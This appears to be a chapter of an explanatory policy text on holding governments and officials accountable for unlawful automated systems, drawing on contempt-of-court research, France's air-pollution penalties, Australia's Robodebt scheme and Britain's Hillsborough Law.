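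A lawsuit can delay needed work on a system. Idaho's programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test its formula regularly. It stopped because its lawyers advised against any testing or improvement during the case.

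## What can a court do when a government does not obey?

Idaho still had no new care-budget system in January 2026, although a judge had found the state in contempt. Courts have no police or treasury of their own, so they depend on the executive to enforce an order that a government ignores.

In the United States, Justice Department marshals jail people who disobey federal judges and collect the fines those judges impose. That works well enough against a company or a state. But when a federal agency disobeys, the Justice Department is usually defending it in court. The Constitution also forbids spending treasury money without Congress's approval, so a fine on a federal agency might be impossible to collect.

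Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, argued that these obstacles are smaller than they look. A statute requires the marshals to carry out court orders, and they routinely do. A president who called them off would start a constitutional crisis, and few disputes with an agency are worth that. An agency could probably pay a fine out of the budget Congress had already approved. If judges rarely punish agencies, there must be other reasons, and Parrillo searched court files for them.

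Contempt can be civil or criminal. Civil contempt is meant either to compensate the other side or to make someone obey, for example by fining them daily or jailing them until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.

### Deadlines, reports and monitors

Judges usually try milder steps first. One judge told the Interior Department to make a wildlife rule promptly and report every 60 days. The department did nothing for almost 13 months, so the judge replaced "promptly" with deadlines of three months to start and under three years to finish. Another judge spent six years adjusting his orders before the federal health department gave Medicare patients clearer letters about refused benefits. Tennessee's dispute over its TennCare letters could easily take as long.

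Judges are patient partly because they cannot tell whether an agency is unable or unwilling to comply. In a later essay based on case files, Parrillo (2019) found that the main problem was that judges had trouble finding out why an agency was falling short and whether it could do more.

A court-appointed monitor, such as Idaho's special master, can help by questioning staff and reading records. Monitors seem to be rare in cases against federal agencies. Parrillo cites two, in cases against the CIA and the Army Corps of Engineers, as examples of unusually intrusive supervision. A monitor for an automated system would need the skills and access to test it, since the department's own staff may not understand it. If the monitor reports that the department has done nothing, the judge still has to decide how to respond.

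### What happened in 82 cases

Parrillo's team searched a database of federal court opinions, mostly from after 1945, and found 67 cases in which a judge held a federal agency or official in contempt. The team also searched court dockets since about 1990 and found 1,437 lawsuits with a contempt motion or similar proceeding, roughly one a week. This second search added 15 contempt findings, for a total of 82. Even if all 82 had come from those 1,437 lawsuits, fewer than 6% of the lawsuits would have led to a contempt finding.

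In 43 of the 82 cases, the judge imposed no penalty or only made the agency pay some of its opponents' legal fees. In the other 39, the judge tried something harsher.

| What the judge tried | Cases | Cases in which it stood |
|---|---|---|
| A fine on the agency | 13 | 3 |
| Jail for an official, or a credible threat of it | 4 | 3 |
| A fine on an official | 9 | 4 |
| A fine on a government lawyer for misconduct in the case | 7 | 5 |
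| Disciplinary proceedings against a government lawyer | 2 | 2 |
| A ruling against the agency on part of the dispute | 4 | 4 |
| **All** | **39** | **21** |

Parrillo concluded that the higher courts show a "virtually complete unwillingness to allow sanctions". More than half of the sanctions stood, but these were mostly small. The three fines on agencies that stood were tiny, and nobody appealed them. No official spent more than a few hours in jail. A fine of $500,000 a day on the Army Corps of Engineers, about 4% of its daily budget, did not stand.

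Higher courts sometimes stepped in at the last moment. In 1951 an appeals court was two days from jailing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer when Supreme Court justices stopped it. His opponents then settled for much less than they had won.

Judges have practical reasons to hesitate before punishing a government agency. A fine can use up money the agency needs to comply, and jailing its head disrupts all its other work. It is also hard to identify who is to blame. In a contraception case involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Edward Korman, a judge with 26 years' experience, admitted, "I don't exactly know how to hold the FDA in contempt". The agency had complied shortly before the hearing.

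State agencies are more exposed to court fines than federal agencies are. Pennsylvania's welfare department paid more than $1.2 million in daily fines and never got the money back. Most benefit formulas like Idaho's belong to states, so federal judges have stronger tools for enforcing orders about them than Parrillo's main findings suggest.

### Why officials feared a finding without a penalty

Parrillo thinks a contempt finding works mainly through shame. Federal officials work among lawyers, legislators, journalists and colleagues who expect the government to obey court orders, and a finding publicly identifies someone who did not. The political scientist Robert Hume interviewed about 35 current and former officials, one of whom told him, "If we think there might be a contempt citation, we will back off." In 2002 Interior Secretary Gale Norton thought a contempt finding damaged her reputation,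 so she hired a private lawyer to fight it, even though it cost her department only legal fees.

Officials have an obvious motive to tell interviewers that they respect the courts, so statistical studies of how long agencies take to write regulations are better evidence. These studies generally find that court deadlines speed agencies up. Neither kind of evidence shows whether officials comply out of shame or out of a remote fear of jail. Parrillo suspects that the higher courts deliberately maintain that fear by blocking sanctions without ever ruling them out.

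Shaming officials can also do damage. In the same dispute, over money that the government held for Native Americans, the judge began contempt proceedings against about 80 employees. Staff then tried to avoid working on the accounts. According to one former department lawyer, the department also dropped, for more than a year, a plan to check a sample of accounts because the judge had called the idea contemptuous.

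### The test of 2025 and 2026

Shame works this way only while disobedience looks rare and officials care what the courts and their supporters think. Parrillo warned in 2018 that party loyalty could weaken the effect of shame if each party dismissed findings against its own people.

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of court records. In the 15 months after President Trump returned to office, judges ruled that his administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which judges had blocked one of its actions. The review also found about 250 other violations in individual immigration cases. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025, since updated) had counted at least 740 such immigration cases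 by June 2026.

These counts include rulings and concerns that fell short of contempt, so they are not directly comparable to Parrillo's 82. Even so, disobedience no longer seems rare. Judge Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota listed 96 orders that ICE had violated across 74 cases, according to Balls and Strikes. He wrote that the agency had probably violated more orders in January 2026 than some agencies had in their entire existence.

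Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the disputed policy, limited what the judge could do about the disobedience, or both. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning". His explanation fits some of the cases, but a party that expects to win on appeal still has to obey an order until a court suspends it. Officials who ignore an order and later win also learn that disobedience can work.

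In the best-known case, Judge James Boasberg ordered the US government on 15 March 2025 not to deport a group of Venezuelans under an 18th-century law, and to turn back planes already in the air. The planes flew on to El Salvador, where the men spent four months in a notorious prison. The government denies disobeying the order. According to JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026), Boasberg began a criminal contempt inquiry to find out who had authorised the planes to continue, and two of three appeal judges stopped it in April 2026, more than a year after his order.

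The full appeals court set that decision aside in June (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reported that the court heard three hours of argument on 29 September and did not indicate when it would rule. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts had still not settled whether Boasberg could investigate them.

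In another case, the government deported a 19-year-old asylum seeker despite three court orders. Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*, reported that Judge Stephanie Gallagher held the government in contempt, the second such finding in the same class action, and ordered it to bring him back. Officials blamed "communication errors" and had learned of the deportation from the class's lawyers. If such errors were the cause, shaming the department was the wrong remedy, because it needed a reliable way to tell its staff whom they could not deport.

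Parrillo's conclusion therefore holds only under the conditions he set. Contempt still has some force. Minnesota's top federal prosecutor appeared in person before two judges to ask them not to find the administration in contempt, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judges Are Slowly Realizing They Can Treat Trump Like Anyone Else*. The best-documented defiance concerns policies that matter a great deal to the White House, above all immigration. An agency with an obscure benefits formula may still react to a contempt motion much as agencies did before 2025, but courts can't rely on ICE to react that way over its face-recognition app.

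### €10 million for every half-year

A periodic penalty payment puts a price on delay, which an ordinary fine does not. In the earlier formula, an appeal that a department expects to lose still pays if m × v > c (months of delay times the system's monthly value, against legal costs). Add a penalty of q for each month, of which a share r comes back through the department's budget. Delay then pays only if

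m × (v − (1 − r) × q) > c

In the earlier example (€50,000 a month for 24 months, less €300,000 in legal fees), the department gained €900,000. A penalty of €40,000 a month would turn that into a €60,000 loss. But if half the penalty were returned to the department, it would still gain €420,000, and if all of it were returned, the full €900,000. A periodic penalty therefore needs to be large, go somewhere other than the department's own budget, and keep accruing during the appeal, which a stay would prevent.

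In July 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, set a penalty of €10 million for every half-year that the government was late in complying with the court's ruling on air pollution. Such payments normally go into the state budget, but because the state was paying, the court chose other recipients, according to The Connexion's *French government fined record 10m for inaction on air pollution*.

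The table combines the list for the first payment, from the Conseil d'État's *Air pollution*, with the sums in a later decision by the same court.

| Recipient | 2021 (one half-year) | 2022 (two half-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Les Amis de la Terre, the association that brought the case | €0.1 million | €0.05 million |
| Ademe, the environment and energy agency | €3.3 million | €5.95 million |
| Cerema, a public research and advice centre | €2.5 million | €5 million |
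| Anses, the health and safety agency | €2 million | €4 million |
| Ineris, the institute for industrial risks | €1 million | €2 million |
| Others, in 2021 four regional air-monitoring associations | €1.1 million | €3 million |
| **Total** | **€10 million** | **€20 million** |

Four public agencies received 88% of the money in 2021 and 85% in 2022, so most of it left the general budget but stayed in the public sector. This was better than a fine the state pays to itself, because the agencies could spend the money on cleaner air. But if the finance ministry had cut their grants by the same amount, the general budget would have recovered that money. The associations' share was harder to recover, and the court made it somewhat larger in 2022.

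The first €30 million came to less than 50 cents per inhabitant. In October 2022, five years after Les Amis de la Terre had gone to court, the government had still not fully complied. The Conseil d'État (2022) found that pollution was still above the legal limits in places but that the situation had improved since August 2021, so it left the penalty rate unchanged. The penalty may have contributed to the improvement, though newer cars would have reduced pollution somewhat anyway.

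American judges have designed fines in two other ways that might suit benefits systems. One appeals court allowed fines on Massachusetts's welfare department of $100 per applicant for every 60 days of delay, so the total rose with the number of people waiting. At that rate, delays for all 3,600 of Idaho's budget holders would cost the state more than $2 million a year. In a case against Washington State, a judge used the contempt fines to pay for work the state had to do to comply. Fines used this way don't leave an agency too poor to obey, but the agency loses only control over how the money is spent.

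### Fining the person in the courtroom

A judge can also penalise an individual for disobeying. In February 2026, Judge Laura Provinzino held Matthew Isihara, a military lawyer helping the Justice Department in Minnesota, in civil contempt over the treatment of a man whom ICE had released. The Daily Beast's *Judge Finds DOJ Lawyer in Contempt in Major Escalation* reported a fine of $500 a day. Minnesota's top federal prosecutor called the contempt finding "a lawless abuse of judicial power", according to The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet*.

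A daily fine on a lawyer gets attention quickly, because the lawyer must face the judge again and wants to keep a licence to practise. But the lawyer may have no power over the officials who caused the problem. That could explain why Judge Schiltz, in a passage that Just Security published, warned ICE that he might summon officials in person. Appeal courts do not always allow such a summons. In 2010, one ruled that a judge could not make the head of the EPA attend a hearing as a kind of punishment for not complying.

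Fines on officials themselves have been rare and small. Parrillo found only three that stood against an agency that had truly disobeyed. They ranged from $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars, and all three punished past conduct. Employers almost always pay such fines for their staff. A judge can forbid this, but then has to be confident of fining the right person. That can be especially hard with an automated system because, as in Idaho, nobody may understand the whole system.

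### Can a judge tell whether software has changed?

None of these cases concerned AI. Apart from the differences between countries, the comparison is limited because compliance with an order about AI can be harder to check. It is easy to establish whether a plane turned around, and France had monitoring stations to measure its air. If a judge orders a department to make its fraud model fair, people have to agree on a test, run it and repeat it after every update. Otherwise, it is unclear when a daily penalty should start or stop.

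An agency can also obey an order without achieving the order's purpose. In 1984 a judge ordered the EPA to set limits on radioactive emissions, although the agency's scientific advisers thought the proposed limits had no scientific basis. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, withdrew the proposal, and the judge found him in contempt. The EPA then issued limits so loose that industry already met them. Those limits satisfied the order, and environmental groups would have needed a new lawsuit to challenge them.

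A department told to assess the risks of its software could evade the order by just filling in a form. Orders that specify a result are harder to evade and easier to enforce. For example, a claimant could check compliance with Idaho's budget freeze by comparing two letters.

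## Does holding officials personally responsible change conduct?

Contempt of court penalises an official for disobeying a judge, not for launching an unlawful system. Australia has gone further than most countries in examining the decisions behind such a system. After the Robodebt scheme claimed false debts from people on benefits, a royal commission, a disciplinary inquiry and an anti-corruption commission investigated what individual officials had known and done. The last of them reported in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

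### How an average became a debt

Australia's welfare agency, now called Services Australia, says it piloted Robodebt in early 2015 and ran it under several official names until late 2019. Software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match, people got a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. When it had no better evidence, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that average every fortnight.

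This was a fixed formula, not machine learning, and anyone can reproduce the mistake by hand. Take a woman who studies for half the year on a benefit of $500 a fortnight, then works for the other half at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The rules are simplified and the amounts invented.)

| Per fortnight | While she studies | While she works |
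|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings the formula assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | None |
| Benefit the formula allows | $50 | None claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | None |

Her yearly income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight. The formula assigns half of her wages to the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, so it produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

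Income averaging works for someone with a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the robodebt scheme for the royal commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017 but could hardly believe the government was using it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

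Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averages, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reported that the new system in effect made recipients prove they did not owe a debt. Many would have needed payslips from years earlier. Hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly accused, and some went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

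### It was cheaper to lose than to appeal

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, began ruling that an average alone did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor followed them in other people's cases.

A ruling at this first level was unpublished and settled only the case in front of the tribunal, but an appeal could have produced a public precedent. If one person in a hundred challenges a debt and wins, a department that accepts every defeat gives up 1% of its debts, while one that appeals and loses may have to give up all of them. The department therefore had a reason not to appeal, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

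The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) named the tribunal, the lawyers involved, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

The government changed its practice after Deanna Amato, who had received a debt based on averaging, sued in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts on averages alone. Days later it conceded that Amato's debt was not valid, and the court made a declaration to that effect. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

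Robodebt most likely stopped because the government expected to lose a lawsuit over it. A class action that began the same year probably added to the pressure. Compensation and official findings of personal misconduct came only later, so they cannot have ended the scheme, although some officials may have feared them.

### A$2.4 billion, mostly in debts that people never owed

The government settled the class action in 2020. By then it had withdrawn about A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Judge Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but was not convinced that the government had known it was unlawful. He thought one should usually choose "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation,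 as InDaily's *Judge blasts ‘shameful’ Centrelink robodebt, approves $1.2b settlement* (2021) reported.

The royal commission then obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants went back to court in 2024, arguing that the first settlement was too low given this evidence. In 2025 the government agreed to pay much more without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026.

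| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts withdrawn (including about 751 million to refund) | 1,763 |
| Compensation in the first settlement | 112 |
| Compensation in the second settlement | 475 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement, at most | 73.5 |
| **Total** | **2,423.5** |

The New Daily put the cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure probably combines the debts the government withdrew with the further A$660 million or so that it paid or agreed to pay. Almost three quarters of the total is withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to claim, so giving them up was not a penalty.

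The inquiry raised compensation from A$112 million to A$587 million, after the public learned what officials had known. Their knowledge matters in law because an official who knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and causes harm commits a civil wrong called misfeasance in public office. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the second settlement, lists misfeasance among its subjects, along with "ministerial incompetence".

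Misfeasance depends on an individual's state of mind, but a later government paid the Robodebt settlement with taxpayers' money. When Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, she attributed the harm to the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. Michigan's officials could similarly blame their predecessors when they settled over the fraud software those predecessors had used.

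Compensation is coming late for the victims. About 125,000 people registered. Those who choose a fixed payment were to receive between A$350 and A$1,750 under the ranges in the court's notice, depending on what happened to their debt. Those who claim individually can get up to A$50,000 for a personal injury, such as a psychiatric illness, but according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, these payments should start only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

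### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

The royal commission examined who had known what. It obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to its preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In July 2023 it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a chapter sealed to avoid prejudicing later cases. This also delayed any embarrassment, because the public had no official confirmation of their names until 2026.

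The public service held its own disciplinary inquiry, which reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two were former heads of departments. The public service can demote or fine its employees but not people who have already left, so the findings were the only sanction for most of the senior people involved.

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate any of the six. In October 2024 its independent inspector found that Commissioner Paul Brereton had acted inappropriately in that decision (Johnson, 2024, *Anti-Corruption Commissioner found to have engaged in 'officer misconduct' over Robodebt balldrop*). The commission started an investigation in April 2025, without Brereton, and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

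On 11 March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister.

Mark Withnell was a senior manager in the department that ran the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Withnell knew in 2015 that averaging would be central to the scheme but told officials in the Department of Social Services, who were helping to prepare the proposal for a cabinet committee, that it would not involve averaging. The commission was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead the committee itself, and thought colleagues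 might have persuaded him that no new law was needed.

Serena Wilson was a deputy secretary in the Department of Social Services, which received legal advice about the proposal in 2014. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Wilson left this advice out of a response to him. She also let him believe that a change to the scheme had removed the need for legislation. The commission found that she did this intentionally.

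Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution based on these findings. The commission can make people answer its questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial. The commission thought that without Withnell's and Wilson's admissions, a jury would have reasonable doubt about what they knew and intended.

Compulsory questioning increases the chance of proof (d in the earlier formula for audits) because people have to explain themselves. But it can reduce the chance of punishment after that (s) if a prosecution then fails for lack of other evidence. This may be worth it when a government mainly wants to know what went wrong. It is less useful as a deterrent, since an official might reasonably conclude that the worst outcome is a critical report ten years later.

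### Deception was corrupt, but was running the scheme?

Both findings concern misleading other officials. If Withnell had told the Department of Social Services plainly that the scheme would use averages, and ministers had approved it anyway, the commission would have found no deception, but people would still have received false debts.

This is partly because the commission was investigating particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the whole scheme, and had to decide whether conduct was corrupt. An official who honestly but carelessly believes that a scheme is lawful is not corrupt. The subjects listed in the 2026 court judgment include the failure of ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful. That failure affected far more people than one misleading reply to the Ombudsman, but no individual has paid a court-imposed financial penalty for it.

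There are still good reasons to punish deception. An unlawful scheme lasts longer when the people who could stop it do not have the facts. If the Ombudsman had received the 2014 advice in 2017, he might have challenged the scheme's legality more than two years before the government conceded that it was unlawful.

Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek note in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the Australian government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) made no recommendations of its own. In its executive summary, it reasoned that changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman should prevent the same kind of corruption. Those changes also deal mainly with candour.

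The rules on automated decisions have changed more slowly. The royal commission called for a clear legal framework for them, and the government was still consulting on one in late 2024. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs. The disclosure may help people learn that a program was involved, but the duty does not require anyone to check that the program follows the law.

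Practice did not change quickly either. Eight months after the royal commission had exposed how officials handled unwelcome legal advice about Robodebt, the employment department had unwelcome legal advice of its own, about software that was cancelling job seekers' payments. It let the software keep running for four months. That delay was much shorter than Robodebt's four years, but if personal embarrassment were a strong deterrent, we would expect it to have worked best so soon after a front-page inquiry.

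### Who pays when an official loses in court?

In *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz found that police officers in 44 large American jurisdictions had paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that victims received from lawsuits against them between 2006 and 2011. The officers' employers paid nearly all the rest.

Indemnification, in which an employer pays some or all of the damages an official owes, works like a circular fine in Becker's formula. If the official has a probability p of owing damages f, and the employer pays a share i of them, the official's expected penalty is p × (1 − i) × f. An officer with a 10% chance of owing $1 million would expect to lose $100,000 without indemnification, but only $20 if the employer pays 99.98%.

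Qualified immunity protects many American officials from personal liability, and it usually applies unless a court has already found similar conduct unlawful. For new software, there may be no such ruling. Officials in the first department to use a particular kind of risk score would then have the most protection, even though they have the least experience of what can go wrong.

Abolishing indemnification would be a poor way to compensate victims, because officials are not rich enough. If the six people the royal commission referred had been liable for the A$475 million, each would have owed about A$79 million. Software can harm hundreds of thousands of people at once, so victims need the state's money even when an individual was at fault.

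In Italy, the state pays first, and its Court of Auditors can then order an official whose gross negligence caused the loss to repay some or all of it. A privacy fine on a public body can count as such a loss. This solves the problem of the state paying a fine to itself, because some of the money comes from the official. It suits a €10,000 fine on a school better than the €2.75 million fine on the Dutch finance minister, which no civil servant could repay.

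Italy also illustrates the main disadvantage, which is that officials may delay decisions for fear of liability. In 2020 its government suspended this liability for officials who acted with gross negligence, but kept it for those who negligently failed to act. It believed officials were delaying contracts and permits because a signature could cost them their savings, a fear known as *paura della firma* (fear of signing). The government extended the suspension several times, so it evidently thought the fear was real, but the extensions don't show how many decisions officials had delayed.

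### Britain's bill on candour

Britain is about to make individual officials criminally liable for some kinds of dishonesty. The House of Commons unanimously approved the Public Office (Accountability) Bill on 14 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law after a 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 football fans. Police covered up their mistakes in the disaster and blamed the crowd.

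The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public bodies and officials to be candid with public inquiries and coroners, who investigate deaths. They would have to come forward if they had relevant information and correct any mistakes in what they had provided. An official who intentionally impeded an investigation by breaking this duty could go to prison for up to two years, and in some cases recklessness would be enough. The person in charge of the body would also have to take all reasonable steps to make sure it complied. In a committee debate, one of the bill's supporters called this crucial if leaders are to "feel personally accountable" (Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025)).

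Some contractors would have the same duty. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) gives the example of a company whose defective software seriously affects the public, as in the Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which sub-postmasters were blamed for false losses shown by a faulty accounting system.

The bill also creates an offence of misleading the public in a seriously improper way. It replaces the common-law offence of misconduct in public office with two new ones: seriously improper acts and breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury. The ministry does not intend these two to cover more conduct than the old offence.

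As the bill left the Commons, its new duty of candour would not have covered the conduct in the Robodebt case. The duty applied only to inquiries and inquests, and Wilson misled an ombudsman. Ministers could extend it to other investigations later. Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a briefing by a legal charity, had urged Parliament to include ombudsman investigations. The government plans to include the most important ones, according to *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, an account by Vaz, a member of Parliament. Withnell misled another department rather than an investigation, so that change would not cover such conduct. A prosecutor might try the offence of seriously improper acts in either case, but would have to show wrongdoing of the most serious kind.

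Running an unlawful system would not in itself be an offence under the bill, just as it was not in itself corrupt in Australia. An official who openly defended a bad formula at an inquiry would have complied with the duty of candour. The offence of failing to prevent death or serious injury might apply in an extreme case, but only to someone who had a duty to prevent it.

Lawless expected the bill to become law within weeks of the Commons vote. On 26 November 2026 it was still in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. The next vote was due on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's campaign page *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*. The campaigners object that the offence of misleading the public applies to members of either house only when they are acting as ministers. The government replies that Parliament regulates its own members.

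### Officials who can lose will avoid risks

The strongest objection to personal liability is that it makes officials too cautious. Suppose a new system would save the public $10 million but has a 5% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, far less than the savings, so the system is worth adopting. But the official who approves it gets none of the savings and may lose her job if it goes wrong, so she has an incentive to refuse or to ask for another year of studies.

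Without liability, officials have the opposite bias. An official who gets credit for savings and no blame for harm has a reason to approve the same system even if the chance of harm is 80% and the expected harm is $16 million. Robodebt looks more like this case, because the government had counted on the scheme as a budget measure and the people likely to be harmed had little influence.

Caution can also make conduct worse. Chilean officials who feared auditors switched to contracts that the auditors hardly checked. An official who is liable for approving an AI system, but not for the manual process it replaces, may keep the manual process even if it makes more mistakes. The official could also avoid liability by describing the AI system as a spreadsheet.

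Another objection is that blame tends to fall on whoever is easiest to blame. Junior staff write the emails and the code, so their names are on the documents. Ministers and senior managers often give instructions in meetings and can say that they relied on their advisers. They may even be better off not asking whether a scheme is lawful, because then they have no answer to conceal. A department that buys its software can blame the supplier, which will blame the department's specification.

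The Australian case only partly supports this. The two people found to have acted corruptly were senior managers, not junior staff, and the commission published its evidence about all six. But the highest-ranking politician among them was cleared. That may be right, since a minister misled by officials has a good defence. But it leaves voters to hold ministers accountable for failing to ask questions, and voters don't do so reliably. The Dutch cabinet, for example, resigned over the childcare-benefit scandal in January 2021, and its prime minister won the election two months later.

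With software, it may also be hard to find one person who is responsible. One department ran Robodebt while another was responsible for the benefits law, which made it easier for each to rely on the other. In Idaho, no official could explain how the care-budget formula worked. Australia needed a royal commission and then a year of hearings to establish what two managers had intended, and no government will do that for every faulty system. The second report alone ran to 445 pages, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

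### Putting a name on each system

A cheaper approach is to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A government could require a named senior official to sign for each automated system that affects people's rights. The official would confirm that they had read the legal advice and the test results, and that the system was lawful as far as they knew. They would sign again after every major change and formally hand over the duty when they left the post.

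Requiring an official's signature would partly answer the objection about diffuse responsibility, because investigators would not need a million documents to find out who was in charge. The official might still not understand the software, but would have a strong reason to get it explained before signing. Junior staff would also have some protection, provided the rules barred senior managers from delegating the signature.

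It would also link running an unlawful system to the kind of deception that existing laws already punish. In 2015 nobody had to sign a statement that averaging was lawful. An official required to sign one and attach the 2014 advice could have asked for legislation, dropped the scheme or signed a statement they knew to be doubtful. If they had signed, an investigator would have had a document to show a jury, instead of having to rely on admissions that were inadmissible in court.

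To limit excessive caution, the penalty should depend on how the official behaved rather than how much harm followed. An official who tested the system, recorded the doubts and stopped it when problems appeared should not be punished even if the damage was large, but one who ignored a written legal warning for four months should be. Dismissal or demotion is probably a better penalty than damages, because an employer cannot indemnify someone against losing a job. But it has to come quickly, and Withnell's post in the department ended in 2017, according to Information Age, nine years before the commission published its findings.

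The evidence that such a rule would work is indirect. Brazilian mayors stole less when audits gave them more reason to fear prosecution, and American officials go to some trouble to avoid a contempt finding. But the Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement, and most software failures are mismanagement. Requiring an official's signature would not provide the staff or money to test a system properly, but it could make the official ask for them, because a written refusal would move some of the responsibility to whoever refused.

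Signing may also become a formality. US agencies already have chief AI officers, yet some agencies missed the deadline for safeguards. The official who signs needs the authority to switch the system off, and someone outside the department has to check some of the signed statements against the system.
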